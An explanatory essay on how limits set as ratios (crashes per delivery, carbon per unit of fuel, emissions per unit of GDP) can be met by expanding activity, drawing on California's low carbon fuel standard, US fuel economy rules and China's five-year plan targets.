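# Ratio-based safety limits that can be met by expanding the risky activity

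## Limits on a ratio and limits on a total

Many safety rules limit harm in proportion to activity. A fuel regulator caps carbon per unit of energy, a hospital law caps patients per nurse, and a company running AI agents might cap the chance of harm per action. Other rules cap the total harm, such as tonnes emitted per year or number of deaths. The two kinds of rule are equivalent only while the amount of activity is fixed. If activity and harm both double, the total doubles but the ratio stays the same.

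The difference between limiting a ratio and limiting a total matters most when the rule applies to an optimizer, meaning a firm, an official or a trained AI system that picks whatever scores best among the options the rule allows. If expanding the risky activity is the easiest way to comply, an optimizer will expand it, even without bad intent.

### Doubling the business

Suppose a city limits each courier firm to one crash per 1,000 deliveries. A firm that makes 100,000 deliveries a year and has 100 crashes just meets the limit.

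Let h be the harm (crashes) and x the exposure, or amount of the risky activity (deliveries). The city has set a ratio limit, which caps harm divided by exposure (h/x ≤ k), where k is one in 1,000. It could instead have set a total limit, which caps total harm (h ≤ B), where B might be 100 crashes.

If the firm grows by a factor of c and its riders are exactly as careful as before, harm becomes ch and exposure becomes cx. The c's cancel in the ratio, so a firm that complied with 100 crashes still complies at ten times the size, with 1,000 crashes. But the firm breaks the total limit as soon as ch exceeds B. Any growth breaks it for a firm already at 100 crashes, and growth beyond fourfold breaks it for a firm with 25.

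The ratio limit can be rearranged as h ≤ kx, which caps total harm at kx. But the firm chooses x, so it can raise the cap by increasing x.

A ratio limit also gives a firm no credit for doing less of the risky activity. A firm in breach with 120 crashes in 100,000 deliveries would prevent 60 crashes by halving its business, but it would still be in breach because its ratio would not change. The same issue arose in Climate Leaders, a voluntary US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme in which companies could set greenhouse gas targets for either total emissions (an absolute target) or emissions per unit of output (an intensity target). EPA's *Guidance on Setting a GHG Reduction Goal* notes that an absolute target gives a company credit for cutting emissions by producing less, but an intensity target does not. It also warns that under an intensity target, total emissions may rise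 even as intensity falls.

A total limit also has gaps. Whoever sets it must choose how long the count runs before it resets and whose harm it includes. A limit of 100 crashes per firm per year does not cap the total for a city, because ten new firms would be allowed another 1,000 crashes a year.

A cap on a percentage works as a limit on a total when the actor can't change the denominator. For example, the ratio indicators that GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group* (2026) lists for company climate reports include current emissions as a percentage of emissions in a base year. The base year is in the past, so producing more today doesn't change the denominator, and a cap on the percentage limits total current emissions.

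### Four ways to comply

The firm described earlier had 120 crashes in 100,000 deliveries, or 1.2 per 1,000. All its riders use motorcycles. It must reduce this rate to 1.0, and the table lists three ways to do so.

| What the firm does | Deliveries | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Trains its riders | 100,000 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Counts 20,000 parcels collected at its own counter as deliveries | 120,000 | 120 | 1.0 |
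| Adds 40,000 van deliveries, which crash 0.5 times per 1,000 | 140,000 | 140 | 1.0 |

The city had training in mind. The counter parcels dilute the ratio by adding harmless units to the denominator, while the amount of harm stays the same. The vans are more interesting because the firm meets the limit with more crashes than it had when it was in breach.

This is possible because van deliveries cause half a crash per 1,000 and the rule allows one, which leaves slack of 0.5 per 1,000. Motorcycle deliveries exceed the limit by 0.2 per 1,000, so each van delivery offsets two and a half motorcycle deliveries, and 40,000 van deliveries offset all 100,000. In general, adding a unit with expected harm r increases total harm by r and changes the slack under a limit of k by k − r. When r is between zero and k, both increase.

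The effect on crashes depends on where the van deliveries come from. If the firm had moved 40,000 of its existing deliveries from motorcycles to vans, crashes would have fallen to 92. If the new van business replaces a rival's motorcycles, crashes across the city may also fall. The ratio improves in all these cases, so a regulator cannot tell from the ratio alone which one has happened.

The remaining way to comply is to take bad units out of the count. The economists Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) proved that a rule like California's limit on carbon per unit of fuel can raise total emissions. They say their analysis covers any policy that regulates a rate when the real target is a level. Their example from outside environmental policy is No Child Left Behind, the US law that required a certain percentage of pupils to pass standardized tests. A school can raise its pass rate by teaching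 better or by having fewer weak pupils sit the test. They cite research on Florida, where schools reclassified low performers as disabled, and so exempt, at higher rates after the state introduced a new test. They also cite research on South Africa, where the pass rate in school-leaving exams rose after 1997 while the number of passes fell slightly, partly because, according to the researchers, schools were responding to political pressure over their pass rates. Holland and colleagues concede that primary and middle schools may have little scope to change who sits an exam, so the incentive may have little effect there.

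### A limit on every unit

The city could prevent most of these manoeuvres by setting a per-unit limit, which each unit must meet separately rather than on average. If every courier has to stay under one crash per 1,000 deliveries, the van drivers' good record can't offset the motorcyclists' crashes. *The Effects on Production and Profits of Different Forms of Pollution Control* describes a US limit from the 1980s under which each new power-station boiler could emit at most 520 nanograms of sulfur dioxide per joule of fuel, however clean the other boilers were.

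A per-unit limit does not restrict the number of units. A utility may build more boilers as long as each one meets the limit.

Suppose each action an automated agent takes has an independent 1% chance of causing one unit of harm, and a rule allows a 1% chance per action. Every action complies with the rule, however many the agent takes. After 100 actions, the expected harm is 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 10,000 actions, the expected harm is 100, and at least one harm is virtually certain.

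To keep the expected number of harms to one over 10,000 actions, the risk per action would have to drop to 0.01%, and to keep the chance of any harm to about 1%, it would have to drop to about 0.0001%. A per-action risk is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many actions there will be.

The expected harm is 100 whether or not the failures are independent. But if they share a cause, and so tend to happen together or not at all, a harmless run is more likely and a bad run is worse.

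An actor whose true rate of harm is below the limit is also more likely to pass a ratio check if it acts more often. Suppose a regulator cannot observe the true risk and instead checks whether harms exceed 1.2% of actions. An actor with a true rate of 1% and 100 actions fails about 26% of the time, since two harms are enough. With 10,000 actions, its expected harm is a hundred times greater, but it fails only about 2% of the time because the observed rate tends to be closer to the true rate.

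### Reward, permission and filler

People often run together three situations in which a ratio limit holds and total harm does not fall. They call for different repairs.

In one case, the rule rewards expansion. The actor is at the limit and adding units loosens it, so the actor adds units it would not otherwise have wanted. The van deliveries are an example if the firm takes them on to lower its crash rate. Fullerton and Heutel, in *The General Equilibrium Incidence of Environmental Mandates*, call the corresponding effect of limits on pollution per unit of output an "output-subsidy effect". Kellogg (2019), in *Output and Attribute-Based Carbon Regulation Under Uncertainty*, describes the same incentive in carbon rules that scale with output, where producing more loosens the constraint. The incentive exists only if the limit binds, since a firm well inside it gains nothing from more room,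 and if the actor has units to add that fall below the limit.

A ratio limit can also merely permit expansion that happens for other reasons. Airlines, for example, add flights to sell tickets, not to improve their accident rate. *Aviation Safety* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, calculated that if the fatal accident rate stayed constant while traffic grew as forecast, fatal accidents in US commercial aviation would rise from an average of six a year in the mid-1990s to nine a year by 2007.

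In response, the government set a target of cutting the rate by 80% by 2007. On GAO's projection, that would have meant about two accidents instead of nine. A ratio limit can therefore reduce a total if it tightens faster than exposure grows. For general aviation, which is mostly private flying, the same programme instead set a target for the total of no more than 350 fatal accidents in 2007. The total is the right quantity to cap, but a cap does not help much if it is as loose as this one. There had been 354 such accidents in 1999, and the interim goal of 379 would have allowed a 7% rise.

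Filler is a different case. It consists of units that exist, or are counted, only to improve the ratio. The word "dilution" comes from the literal version, in which a discharge permit limits milligrams of pollutant per litre of wastewater and a factory complies by adding water. EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) says the agency generally prefers to limit the mass of pollutant per unit of production, such as one pound per 1,000 pounds of product, partly because this leaves less opening for "substituting dilution for treatment". Adding water doesn't change that ratio, and a steel mill is unlikely to make unwanted steel just to increase the denominator.

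A limit on discharge per unit of production stops factories from complying by diluting their wastewater, but it is still a ratio, so a factory that doubles its production is allowed to double its discharge. Regulators also can't always set such a limit. For metal finishing, EPA kept limits on concentration because it found no consistent way to relate discharge to production across such a varied industry.

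A poorly chosen denominator can produce filler by accident, without any fraud. GAO preferred to measure exposure to flying risk in departures because most commercial accidents happen at takeoff or landing. An airline can improve its accident rate per hour flown by replacing short routes with long ones, without making any takeoff safer.

### Why regulators keep choosing ratios

None of this is news to regulators, and they have decent reasons for using ratios anyway.

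A total limit is hard to apply fairly to firms of different sizes. A limit of 100 crashes a year is easy to meet for a firm with five riders and impossible for one with 5,000, so regulators have to negotiate a separate limit for each firm and renegotiate it when firms merge or split. A single ratio can apply to all of them. A ratio also lets a regulator see which of two steelmakers emits less per tonne of steel, which their total emissions alone would not show. *Can Carbon-Intensity Metrics Help Achieve Net Carbon Reductions?* (2021) accepts that lower intensity does not guarantee lower total emissions, at least in the short term, but defends intensity measures because they separate efficiency from growth. A firm's emissions can fall in a recession, for example, without the firm becoming more efficient.

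When GHG Protocol, which writes accounting standards for corporate emissions, surveyed stakeholders, some asked for intensity reporting as an alternative or a complement to comparison with a base year. The situations they cited included growing companies, among them companies in sectors that help the wider economy decarbonize. Their concern has some merit, since a heat pump maker that triples its sales will probably emit more, and few people would want a rule that prevented that growth.

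Rigid limits on a total can also fail politically. Holland and colleagues cite RECLAIM, a Californian emissions market with a fixed cap. It nearly collapsed during the state's electricity crisis after critics argued that the cap was helping to drive up power prices. A limit on the rate would have let emissions rise with demand.

One compromise is to keep the ratio but require companies to disclose the total. EFRAG's *ESRS E1* (2026), the European Union's revised standard for climate reporting, requires a company that has set only an intensity target to also disclose the absolute emissions the target implies. The standard notes that the company may have to report a planned increase, for instance because it expects its business to grow. This disclosure doesn't limit total emissions, but it stops a company from presenting a falling ratio as a falling total. Financial institutions are exempt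 for the emissions they finance if they meet certain conditions. The European Commission's delegated act makes the revised standards compulsory from financial year 2027.

Kellogg makes the best theoretical case for ratios, accepting that output-based limits distort production but finding that they can still work better than a fixed cap when future demand is uncertain. A fixed cap set in ordinary times becomes very expensive in a boom, and a limit that moves with output reduces that expense. If the only uncertainty is about the cost of cutting emissions, a fixed cap is always better. In Kellogg's numerical estimates, a flat limit or something close to it was best for cars, while the best limit for electricity, where demand is much harder to predict, depended substantially on output.

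The result depends on each extra tonne doing about as much damage as the one before. That is a reasonable assumption for carbon dioxide, since one year's emissions add little to a very large stock. It is much less reasonable where harm accumulates towards a threshold, as with a fish population close to collapse, or where a single event would be intolerable. In those cases the regulator needs to limit the total itself, and a ratio limit can fail to do so because it lets the total rise with demand.

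## California's limit on carbon per unit of fuel

California's low carbon fuel standard is a ratio limit on transport fuel. It caps carbon intensity, the greenhouse gas that a fuel causes per unit of energy through its production, transport and use. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger ordered the standard in 2007, and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) adopted it in 2009. The original target was to cut the carbon intensity of the state's fuel by at least 10% from its 2010 level by 2020 (Global ELR, *California Low Carbon Fuel Standard Amendments Take Effect*, 2025). The current version took effect on 1 July 2025 and raised the target for 2030 to a 30% cut (CARB, 2025). The target for 2045 is a 90% cut.

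Newton (2026), in *Policy in Practice*, describes the credit system that suppliers use to comply. Fuel with a carbon intensity below the current limit earns credits, each representing one tonne of emissions, and fuel above the limit generates deficits. Sellers of gasoline and diesel cover their deficits by buying credits from sellers of cleaner fuels, such as renewable diesel, hydrogen and electricity. An oil company can therefore comply without changing its gasoline if others sell enough clean fuel.

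The standard does not limit how much fuel Californians burn or how many credits exist. Suppliers can create more credits by selling more fuel whose carbon per unit is below the limit. Holland and colleagues point out that this makes the market very different from a cap-and-trade programme, in which a government issues a fixed number of permits.

### Two fuels and one limit

Their model represents the market as one firm that makes two fuels. Gasoline, the high-carbon fuel, emits r₁ units of carbon per unit of energy, and ethanol, the low-carbon fuel, emits a smaller amount, r₂. Ethanol costs more to make, and each extra unit of either fuel costs more than the last. The firm cannot affect market prices.

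If the firm sells q₁ units of gasoline and q₂ of ethanol, the standard requires

(r₁q₁ + r₂q₂) / (q₁ + q₂) ≤ k

where the limit k lies between r₂ and r₁. If k were above r₁, any mix would comply, and if it were below r₂, none would. Multiplying out and rearranging gives

(r₁ − k)q₁ ≤ (k − r₂)q₂

The left side is the firm's deficits from gasoline and the right side is its credits from ethanol.

The firm chooses q₁ and q₂ to maximize profit while meeting this constraint. Let λ be the value to the firm of one more tonne of slack. When firms can trade, λ is the price of a credit. The firm then expands its output of each fuel until

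price = marginal cost + λ(r − k)

where marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit and r is the emission rate of the fuel in question. Without the standard, the last term would be absent. For gasoline, r − k is positive, so the term works like a tax. For ethanol it is negative, so the term works like a subsidy. The government collects and pays nothing, because the money passes from gasoline to ethanol, either inside one firm or through the credit market.

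The last term can also be written as λr − λk. The firm pays λ for every tonne of carbon and receives λk for every unit of energy, whichever fuel it comes from. It receives the payment for energy because the limit applies to carbon divided by energy output.

An efficient rule would only charge for damage. If each tonne of carbon does τ dollars of damage, the price of each fuel should equal its marginal cost plus τr. The standard cannot achieve this for both fuels if ethanol emits any carbon, because it subsidizes ethanol even though a tonne of carbon from ethanol does as much damage as a tonne from gasoline (Holland and colleagues, Proposition 1). An exception is a market in which drivers buy the same amount of energy at any price. The payment for energy then does not affect how much they use, and a ratio limit can produce the efficient mix.

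### How total emissions can rise

Under Proposition 2, the standard may raise or lower emissions, and may raise or lower energy sales. Total emissions are intensity multiplied by energy sold, so if the standard lowers intensity, emissions can rise only if energy sales rise. After a 10% cut in intensity, energy sales would have to grow by more than 11% for emissions to increase.

Suppose gasoline emits 100 per unit, ethanol emits 60 and the limit is 90. A firm that starts with 100 units of gasoline and 10 of ethanol emits 10,600, so its intensity is 96.4, which is above the limit. Each unit of gasoline creates a deficit of 10 and each unit of ethanol earns a credit of 30, so to comply the firm must sell at least one unit of ethanol for every three of gasoline.

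| What the firm does | Gasoline | Ethanol | Total energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10 | 110 | 10,600 |
| Only adds ethanol | 100 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 12,000 |
| Replaces gasoline with ethanol | 82.5 | 27.5 | 110 | 9,900 |
| Only cuts gasoline | 30 | 10 | 40 | 3,600 |

The last three rows all have an intensity of exactly 90. Adding ethanol raises emissions by 13%, while cutting gasoline lowers them by 66%. A profit-maximizing firm will usually do some of each. In this example, emissions rise if the firm cuts gasoline by less than about 12%.

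Whether the limit raises or lowers total carbon emissions depends partly on how strongly buyers and producers respond to price. If ethanol output responds strongly and gasoline output hardly at all, the subsidy for ethanol adds more carbon than the tax on gasoline removes.

Holland and colleagues give an example in which a limit on carbon per unit of fuel raises total emissions. Ethanol emits three-quarters as much carbon per unit as gasoline, and the limit is halfway between the two, so it acts as a tax on gasoline and an equal subsidy for ethanol. The marginal cost of gasoline rises steeply with output, so a small cut in output lowers that cost enough to offset the tax. Gasoline output falls only from 24.2 to 18.8 units, while ethanol output rises from 8.4 to 18.8, and emissions increase from 30.5 to 32.8. If the marginal cost of gasoline rises a quarter as steeply, the same limit reduces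 emissions from 94.4 to 61.8.

Emissions can also rise because the limit is too lax. In the table's example, a limit of 90 taxes gasoline at 10λ and subsidizes ethanol at 30λ, while a limit of 70 would tax gasoline at 30λ and subsidize ethanol at 10λ. A lax limit therefore acts mainly as a subsidy and a strict one mainly as a tax. In a second example from Holland and colleagues, where the two fuels have equally steep cost curves, a limit of 0.9 raises emissions from 52.7 to 53.7, but a limit of 0.875 lowers them to 47.7.

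This is a problem for a regulator who wants to start with a loose limit and tighten it later, because the rule is most likely to backfire while the limit is loose. The best available limit may be so loose that it has no effect (Proposition 3). In such a market, any ratio limit strict enough to matter would do more harm than good.

### The same problem in car sales

The economist John Kwoka had found a similar effect in US fuel economy rules, which set a minimum average mileage for the cars each manufacturer sells. The minimum rose from 18 miles per gallon for 1978 models to 27.5 for 1985 models. Kwoka made the argument in *Behavior of an Auto Firm Under the Fuel Economy Constraint* (1980) and in a 1983 journal article. Manufacturers could meet the minimum with better engines and lighter cars, but they could also raise the price of large cars and lower that of small ones. Engineering changes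 were not feasible within a model year, so pricing was then almost the only option.

In Kwoka's example, one manufacturer sells a large car that gets 15 miles per gallon and a small one that gets 25. Without a rule, it sells 3,267 large cars and 3,132 small ones, for an average of 18.6 miles per gallon. To meet a required average of 20, it raises the price of the large car from $8,266 to $8,854 and cuts the price of the small one from $5,067 to $4,804. Sales of large cars fall by 719, but sales of small cars rise by 1,114, so total sales grow from 6,399 to 6,794.

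If each car travels 10,000 miles a year, fuel use falls from 3,431,000 gallons to 3,397,000. The government's method of estimating savings, which held total sales constant, would have given 3,191,000 gallons. The rule achieves only about 14% of the saving estimated by that method.

In principle, total fuel use could even rise, although Kwoka doubted that this was likely. The calculation also counts every additional car as additional driving, so it understates the saving if some buyers of small cars scrapped an older, less efficient car. Kwoka assumed a manufacturer with the power to set prices, but Holland and colleagues showed that the effect does not depend on market power.

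### What the simulations found

Holland and colleagues simulated a national standard using US data from 2005 to see whether emissions would rise in a realistic market. That year, Americans bought the equivalent of 117 billion gallons of gasoline at $2.27 a gallon, and about 2% of it was ethanol. The economists ran seven scenarios because estimates of ethanol's emissions, and of how strongly supply and demand respond to price, varied widely.

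When the standard required a 10% cut in carbon intensity, emissions fell in all seven scenarios, by 11% to 45%. They rose in only one simulation, by 0.1%, when the required cut was 1%. That scenario combined very responsive ethanol supply with unresponsive gasoline supply, so it met both conditions in Proposition 2. Holland and colleagues concluded that a national standard was unlikely to raise emissions.

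This result arises largely because fuel purchases respond little to price. The simulations assumed that a 1% fall in price raises purchases by between 0.1% and 0.5%. For energy sales to grow by the 11% needed to cancel out a 10% cut in carbon intensity, the price would have to fall by about 19% at the top of that range and about 65% at the bottom. In the simulations of a 10% cut, the price always rose, because expanding ethanol production that much was expensive.

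The 45% fall in emissions came from the opposite extreme, where ethanol supply responds little to price and gasoline supply responds strongly. The price of fuel rose to $11.61 a gallon, and energy sales fell by almost 40%. Most of the reduction therefore came from people buying less fuel, even though the rule gives no credit for driving less, sharing cars or taking the bus.

Cost was the larger problem. Across the scenarios with the most and least responsive supply and demand, a 10% cut in intensity cost between $307 and $2,272 per tonne of emissions avoided. The same reductions would have cost $60 to $868 a tonne if the rule had divided emissions by a fixed historical output instead of current output. In the scenario with the 45% reduction, the cost was $836 a tonne with current output and $388 with historical output. In an optimistic scenario with cheap ethanol that emits only a fifth as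 much as gasoline, these costs fell to $161 and $49.

Holland and colleagues cite a review in which 95% of estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide were below about $95. By those estimates, the ratio limit cost more than it was worth in all seven scenarios, while the limit with a fixed denominator cost less than $95 a tonne in four.

The difference arises because the ratio limit requires a particular mix of fuels and encourages too much energy use. In the scenarios with the most and least responsive supply and demand, ethanol had to make up about 40% of the fuel supply under the ratio limit, compared with 3% to 12% under the limit with a fixed denominator. Total fuel use was also higher under the ratio limit, at 97 to 104 billion gallons instead of 89 to 94 billion.

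The ratio limit cost drivers less, which may help explain its political appeal. In the scenario with the most responsive supply and demand, gasoline cost $2.87 a gallon under the ratio limit and $3.52 with the fixed denominator. Consumers lost about $66 billion a year under the ratio limit and $130 billion with the fixed denominator. The combined cost to consumers and producers was much lower with the fixed denominator, at $16 billion rather than $81 billion, but the gains went to producers.

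Once a limit is in place, ethanol producers acting together might profit from overstating their fuel's emissions. In one result, they gained $57 billion a year when ethanol emitted 65% as much as gasoline, but $136 billion when it emitted 85% as much. Dirtier ethanol earns fewer credits per unit, so it takes more of it to offset the same amount of gasoline.

### What happened in California

When CARB approved the current targets, it reported that the standard had cut the carbon intensity of California's fuel by almost 13% and replaced 70% of the state's diesel with cleaner fuels. It also said the programme had displaced 320 million tonnes of emissions from gasoline and diesel since it began.

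The last figure probably overstates the benefit. CARB put the displaced petroleum at more than 30 billion gallons, so the figure comes to at most about 10.7 kilograms of emissions per gallon. Holland and colleagues attribute 11.3 kilograms to a gallon of gasoline over its life cycle. CARB therefore seems to have counted nearly all the emissions of the displaced petroleum without subtracting those of the fuels that replaced it. The figure also doesn't separate out changes that would have happened without the standard.

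Still, the standard seems unlikely to have raised emissions from fuel used in California. For emissions to rise with intensity down by 13%, energy use would have to be about 15% higher than without the standard. But the standard has made gasoline more expensive, which discourages driving. CARB estimated the increase at 10 cents a gallon when it approved the new targets, and Newton cites a state estimate of 18 cents for April 2026. In their 2018 defence of the policy, *Major Policy Attacks on California’s Low Carbon Fuel Standard*, Parson and Hecht call a rise in emissions a theoretical possibility that nobody has observed. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since nobody can directly observe what emissions would have been without the standard, but the price data also suggest that it didn't raise them.

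Costs have also been lower than the simulations suggested. Parson and Hecht report that credits sold for between $160 and almost $190 in October 2018. Except in the scenario with cheap advanced ethanol, the equivalent price in the model was at least $235 for a cut in intensity of only 1%, and above $1,000 for a 10% cut.

The comparison is imperfect because the model covered short-term changes in a national market with only one clean fuel. California has also used renewable diesel and electricity, and a single state can draw clean fuel from the rest of the country. The credit price also excludes any costs covered by federal subsidies. Even so, the simulated prices poorly predicted what suppliers would have to pay for credits.

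Total emissions could be higher than in California's own figures for two reasons. If suppliers buy renewable diesel that another state would otherwise have burned, California's ratio improves but total emissions may not change. CARB's estimates of how much each fuel emits may also be wrong, particularly for fuels made from crops. Holland and colleagues cite research estimating that cellulosic ethanol, made from woody plants and grasses, emits 30% as much as gasoline before counting the effect of clearing land, and 150% as much afterwards. If the ethanol in the table really emitted 110 per unit instead of 60, replacing gasoline with ethanol would raise true emissions from 11,100 to 11,275, although the official figures would show a fall. The revised rules require suppliers to trace crops to where they were grown, and give no credits for fuels made from palm oil.

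The standard had also become easy to meet. CARB's *2025 LCFS Reporting Tool (LRT) Quarterly Data Summary* (2025) shows that suppliers generated 8.54 million credits in the first quarter of 2025, against 5.67 million deficits. IETA's *California Low Carbon Fuel Standard (LCFS) at a Glance* (2025) reports that they had saved up about 40 million unused credits and that the 2025 rules were meant to reduce this surplus. CARB tightened the limit for 2025 in a single step, to 22.75% below the 2010 level.

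A year later, in the first quarter of 2026, the balance had reversed, with suppliers generating 6.93 million credits and 9.77 million deficits, according to CARB's *2026 LCFS Reporting Tool (LRT) Quarterly Data Summary* (2026). They still had 36.86 million saved credits, enough to cover a quarterly shortfall of that size for about three years. CARB's *2025 LCFS Compliance and Credit Clearance Market Information* (2026) shows that every supplier with deficits met its obligation for 2025. Because suppliers can save credits, the fuel sold in a given year can exceed that year's carbon limit even when every supplier complies.

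As the limit tightens, the incentive that worried Holland and colleagues gradually disappears. Parson and Hecht expect conventional corn ethanol to go from earning credits to generating deficits. By 2045, only fuels with at most a tenth of the 2010 carbon intensity would earn credits. If the average fuel met that limit, Californians would have to use ten times as much energy as in 2010 to produce the same emissions. The rule would still not cap total emissions, but exceeding the 2010 total would be very difficult.

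Parson and Hecht also object that economists judge the policy against a uniform carbon price across the economy, which does not exist anywhere. They add that the price in California's own carbon market was only about $15 a tonne when they wrote. A low price encourages the cheapest reductions now, such as more efficient cars, but does little to develop the new fuels that much deeper cuts will need. They therefore see it as an advantage that the standard requires cleaner fuel however much people drive. This is a good reason to have a policy aimed at fuel technology, but it doesn't show that such a policy can replace a limit on total emissions.

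### Fixing the denominator

Holland and colleagues prefer a repair that changes only the denominator, dividing each firm's current emissions by the energy the firm sold in some past period. In the table's example, the denominator stays at 110, so a limit of 90 caps total emissions at 9,900. Adding ethanol then uses up part of the cap instead of increasing the emissions allowed.

The firm's rule for choosing output becomes

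price = marginal cost + λr

There is no longer a payment of λk for each unit of energy, so both fuels are charged in proportion to their carbon. Any binding limit reduces emissions, and a firm can comply by selling less fuel. This is equivalent to a cap-and-trade programme.

The difficulty is choosing the base period, which determines how much each firm may emit for the life of the programme. Firms that anticipate the base period may produce more during it to raise their allowance. A firm that was going to leave the industry anyway would receive a windfall, because it could sell an allowance it no longer needed.

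Using an average of the past five years would keep the baseline up to date but restore part of the original incentive, because producing more today would loosen the limit in each of the next five years. If a firm values each year's benefits at 90% of the previous year's and conditions stay the same, its incentive to produce energy is about 74% as strong as under the current ratio. In the example, ethanol would still receive a subsidy of about 6λ per unit, compared with 30λ under the current ratio. The incentive to produce energy would range from zero for a firm that ignored the future to its full original strength for one that valued the future as much as the present.

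A cleverer option is to base each firm's denominator on its competitors' sales. A firm with a fixed share of 10% would get a denominator equal to one-ninth of everyone else's current output. Its limit would rise with demand across the market, but the firm could not loosen it by producing more. This works only if the shares stay fixed. If regulators updated them to reflect each firm's recent output, a firm could again loosen its limit in later years by producing more.

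A government could also keep the original ratio and add a tax on all fuel. If credits in the example trade at a price equal to the damage per tonne, τ, the standard taxes gasoline at 10τ and subsidizes ethanol at 30τ. A fuel tax of 90τ per unit of energy would bring the total charges to 100τ for gasoline and 60τ for ethanol, which equal the damage each fuel does. Californian drivers already pay a gasoline tax, but credit prices in 2018 were several times the $30 to $60 that Parson and Hecht give as the usual range of damage estimates, so the combination would not have met Holland and colleagues' condition for efficiency.

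### When the limit should move with output

Fixing the denominator has a cost of its own when demand is hard to predict. Kellogg analyses a limit of the form

emissions ≤ a + g × output

where a is a fixed allowance and g is the extra emissions allowed for each unit of output. Setting g to zero gives a fixed cap, and setting a to zero gives a pure ratio limit. Values in between give a mixture.

Tying the limit to output encourages unwanted production, but the loss is very small when g is small. A higher g increases both unwanted production and the loss on the last unit of it, so doubling g roughly quadruples the total loss. When g is small, the benefit of extra room in a boom grows in proportion to g. Some link to output is therefore better than none, as long as the uncertainty is about demand.

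Uncertainty about the cost of cutting emissions, for example from changing fuel prices, has a different effect. In Kellogg's model, output under a fixed cap does not respond to that cost, so linking the cap slightly to output adds hardly any useful flexibility. The loss from unwanted production outweighs that small benefit.

Kellogg estimated the net benefits of each kind of limit, compared with no regulation, for US electricity and cars. In electricity, a pure ratio limit was worth $1.42 billion a year, a fixed cap $1.23 billion, and the best mixture $1.49 billion. Demand for electricity is uncertain over the 15 years Kellogg considered, and emissions rise almost in proportion to demand.

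The ranking of the two pure forms depends on how strongly consumers respond to electricity prices. When Kellogg assumed a stronger response, the fixed cap was worth $2.00 billion and the ratio limit $1.69 billion, because the ratio limit then encouraged more unwanted consumption. The best limit was still a mixture of the two.

For cars, Kellogg compared a limit on fuel per mile with a limit on the total fuel a car uses over its lifetime. The per-mile limit was worth about $25 a vehicle and the lifetime limit about $32. Allowing slightly more fuel for cars that travel farther added only about 30 cents. Demand for driving was fairly predictable, and people who expected to drive more tended to choose more efficient cars, so their fuel use rose less than their mileage.

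When the evidence supported a range of assumptions, Kellogg chose those that favoured limits tied to output. This makes the result for cars more convincing and the result for electricity less convincing. Kellogg did not estimate the effects of California's fuel standard, but much of the fuel it covers goes into cars. The estimates for cars therefore give some reason to expect that a cap on total carbon would work better than the standard, though demand from trucks may be less predictable.

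Kellogg cites research showing that ratio limits can outperform both fixed caps and carbon taxes when some competitors escape regulation. A strict cap might shift production to those competitors, and the ratio limit's subsidy to output helps prevent this. Ratio limits can also perform better when firms with market power are already producing too little.

In Kellogg's main model, though, a carbon tax does better than all of these limits. It would be worth $3.26 billion a year in electricity and $68 a vehicle for cars, about twice as much as the best emissions limit in each case. A cap that moves with something firms cannot influence, such as fuel prices, would also do better. National targets for carbon per unit of GDP, such as China's, could work this way if the government used GDP only to set the total and then divided that total into ordinary permits. The cap would rise in a boom, but no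 firm could raise it by producing more.

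## China's target for carbon per unit of GDP

China's main limit on carbon is a ratio of emissions to GDP, the value of everything its economy produces in a year. The five-year plan approved in March 2026 requires a 17% cut in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP between 2025 and 2030. *Q&A* (Patel, 2026), a guide to the plan for the climate publication Carbon Brief, lists this target as binding. But the plan does not cap total emissions, and it leaves the government to propose a GDP growth figure each year.

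China's emissions market gives each plant allowances in proportion to its output, rather than dividing a national total into permits. China therefore has one ratio limit for the country and another for its plants, and the two create different incentives.

### What the target allows

Total emissions equal GDP multiplied by carbon per unit of GDP. If GDP grows by 5% a year for five years, it becomes 1.05⁵ ≈ 1.276 times as large. The target allows carbon per unit of GDP to be 83% of its 2025 level, so total emissions could rise to 0.83 × 1.276 ≈ 1.059 times their 2025 level and still meet the target.

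| Annual GDP growth | GDP in 2030 (2025 = 100) | Emissions allowed in 2030 (2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 115.9 | 96.2 |
| 3.8% | 120.5 | 100.0 |
| 4.5% | 124.6 | 103.4 |
| 5% | 127.6 | 105.9 |
| 6% | 133.8 | 111.1 |

The target therefore allows emissions to rise whenever economic growth exceeds about 3.8% a year. In *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, Myllyvirta and Schäpe expect growth of 4.5% to 5% and put the permitted increase in emissions at 3% to 6%. To keep emissions level at 5% growth, the plan would have needed to require a cut of about 22% in carbon per unit of GDP.

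The same arithmetic applies to electricity. *Beyond the headline targets* (2026), from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), examines a government plan to cut carbon dioxide per unit of electricity by more than 10% by 2030. If generation grows by 5% a year, a 10% cut allows the power sector to emit about 15% more. With that cut, emissions can rise if generation grows by more than about 2.1% a year.

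China also has a binding quota for clean energy, which must supply 25% of all energy by 2030, up from 21.7% in 2025. This is a ratio too, and power companies can meet it by adding wind farms without closing coal plants. If total energy use grows by 2.5% a year, fossil energy could grow by 8% over the five years and still fall to 75% of the total.

China had an earlier target of cutting energy use per unit of GDP by 20% between 2006 and 2010. China's State Council (2012) reported that the country had basically met its targets, with energy use growing by 6.6% a year and GDP by 11.2%. At those rates, energy use per unit of GDP fell by 19% while total energy use rose by 38%.

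### What counts as carbon

The government also changed which emissions count toward the new target. The old measure covered carbon from fossil fuels that industry burned for energy or used as raw material for chemicals. According to *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* (Myllyvirta, 2026), the new measure adds emissions from industrial processes such as cement-making and leaves out fossil fuels used as raw material. Myllyvirta infers this from a footnote in the official statistics, because the government has not published a full definition.

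Under the old measure, the annual figures add up to a 12.4% fall in carbon per unit of GDP from 2020 to 2025, well short of the 18% target. The 2026 plan instead reported a fall of 17.7%. Combined with official GDP growth, the old figures imply that emissions rose by 14% over the period, while the new figures imply a 7% rise. The difference is about 730 million tonnes a year.

Both changes in coverage improved the trend, because cement production, which was added, had fallen by 30%, and the use of fossil fuels as raw material, which was excluded, had grown by about 13% a year. But Myllyvirta could explain only about half of the difference this way, leaving about 380 million tonnes unaccounted for.

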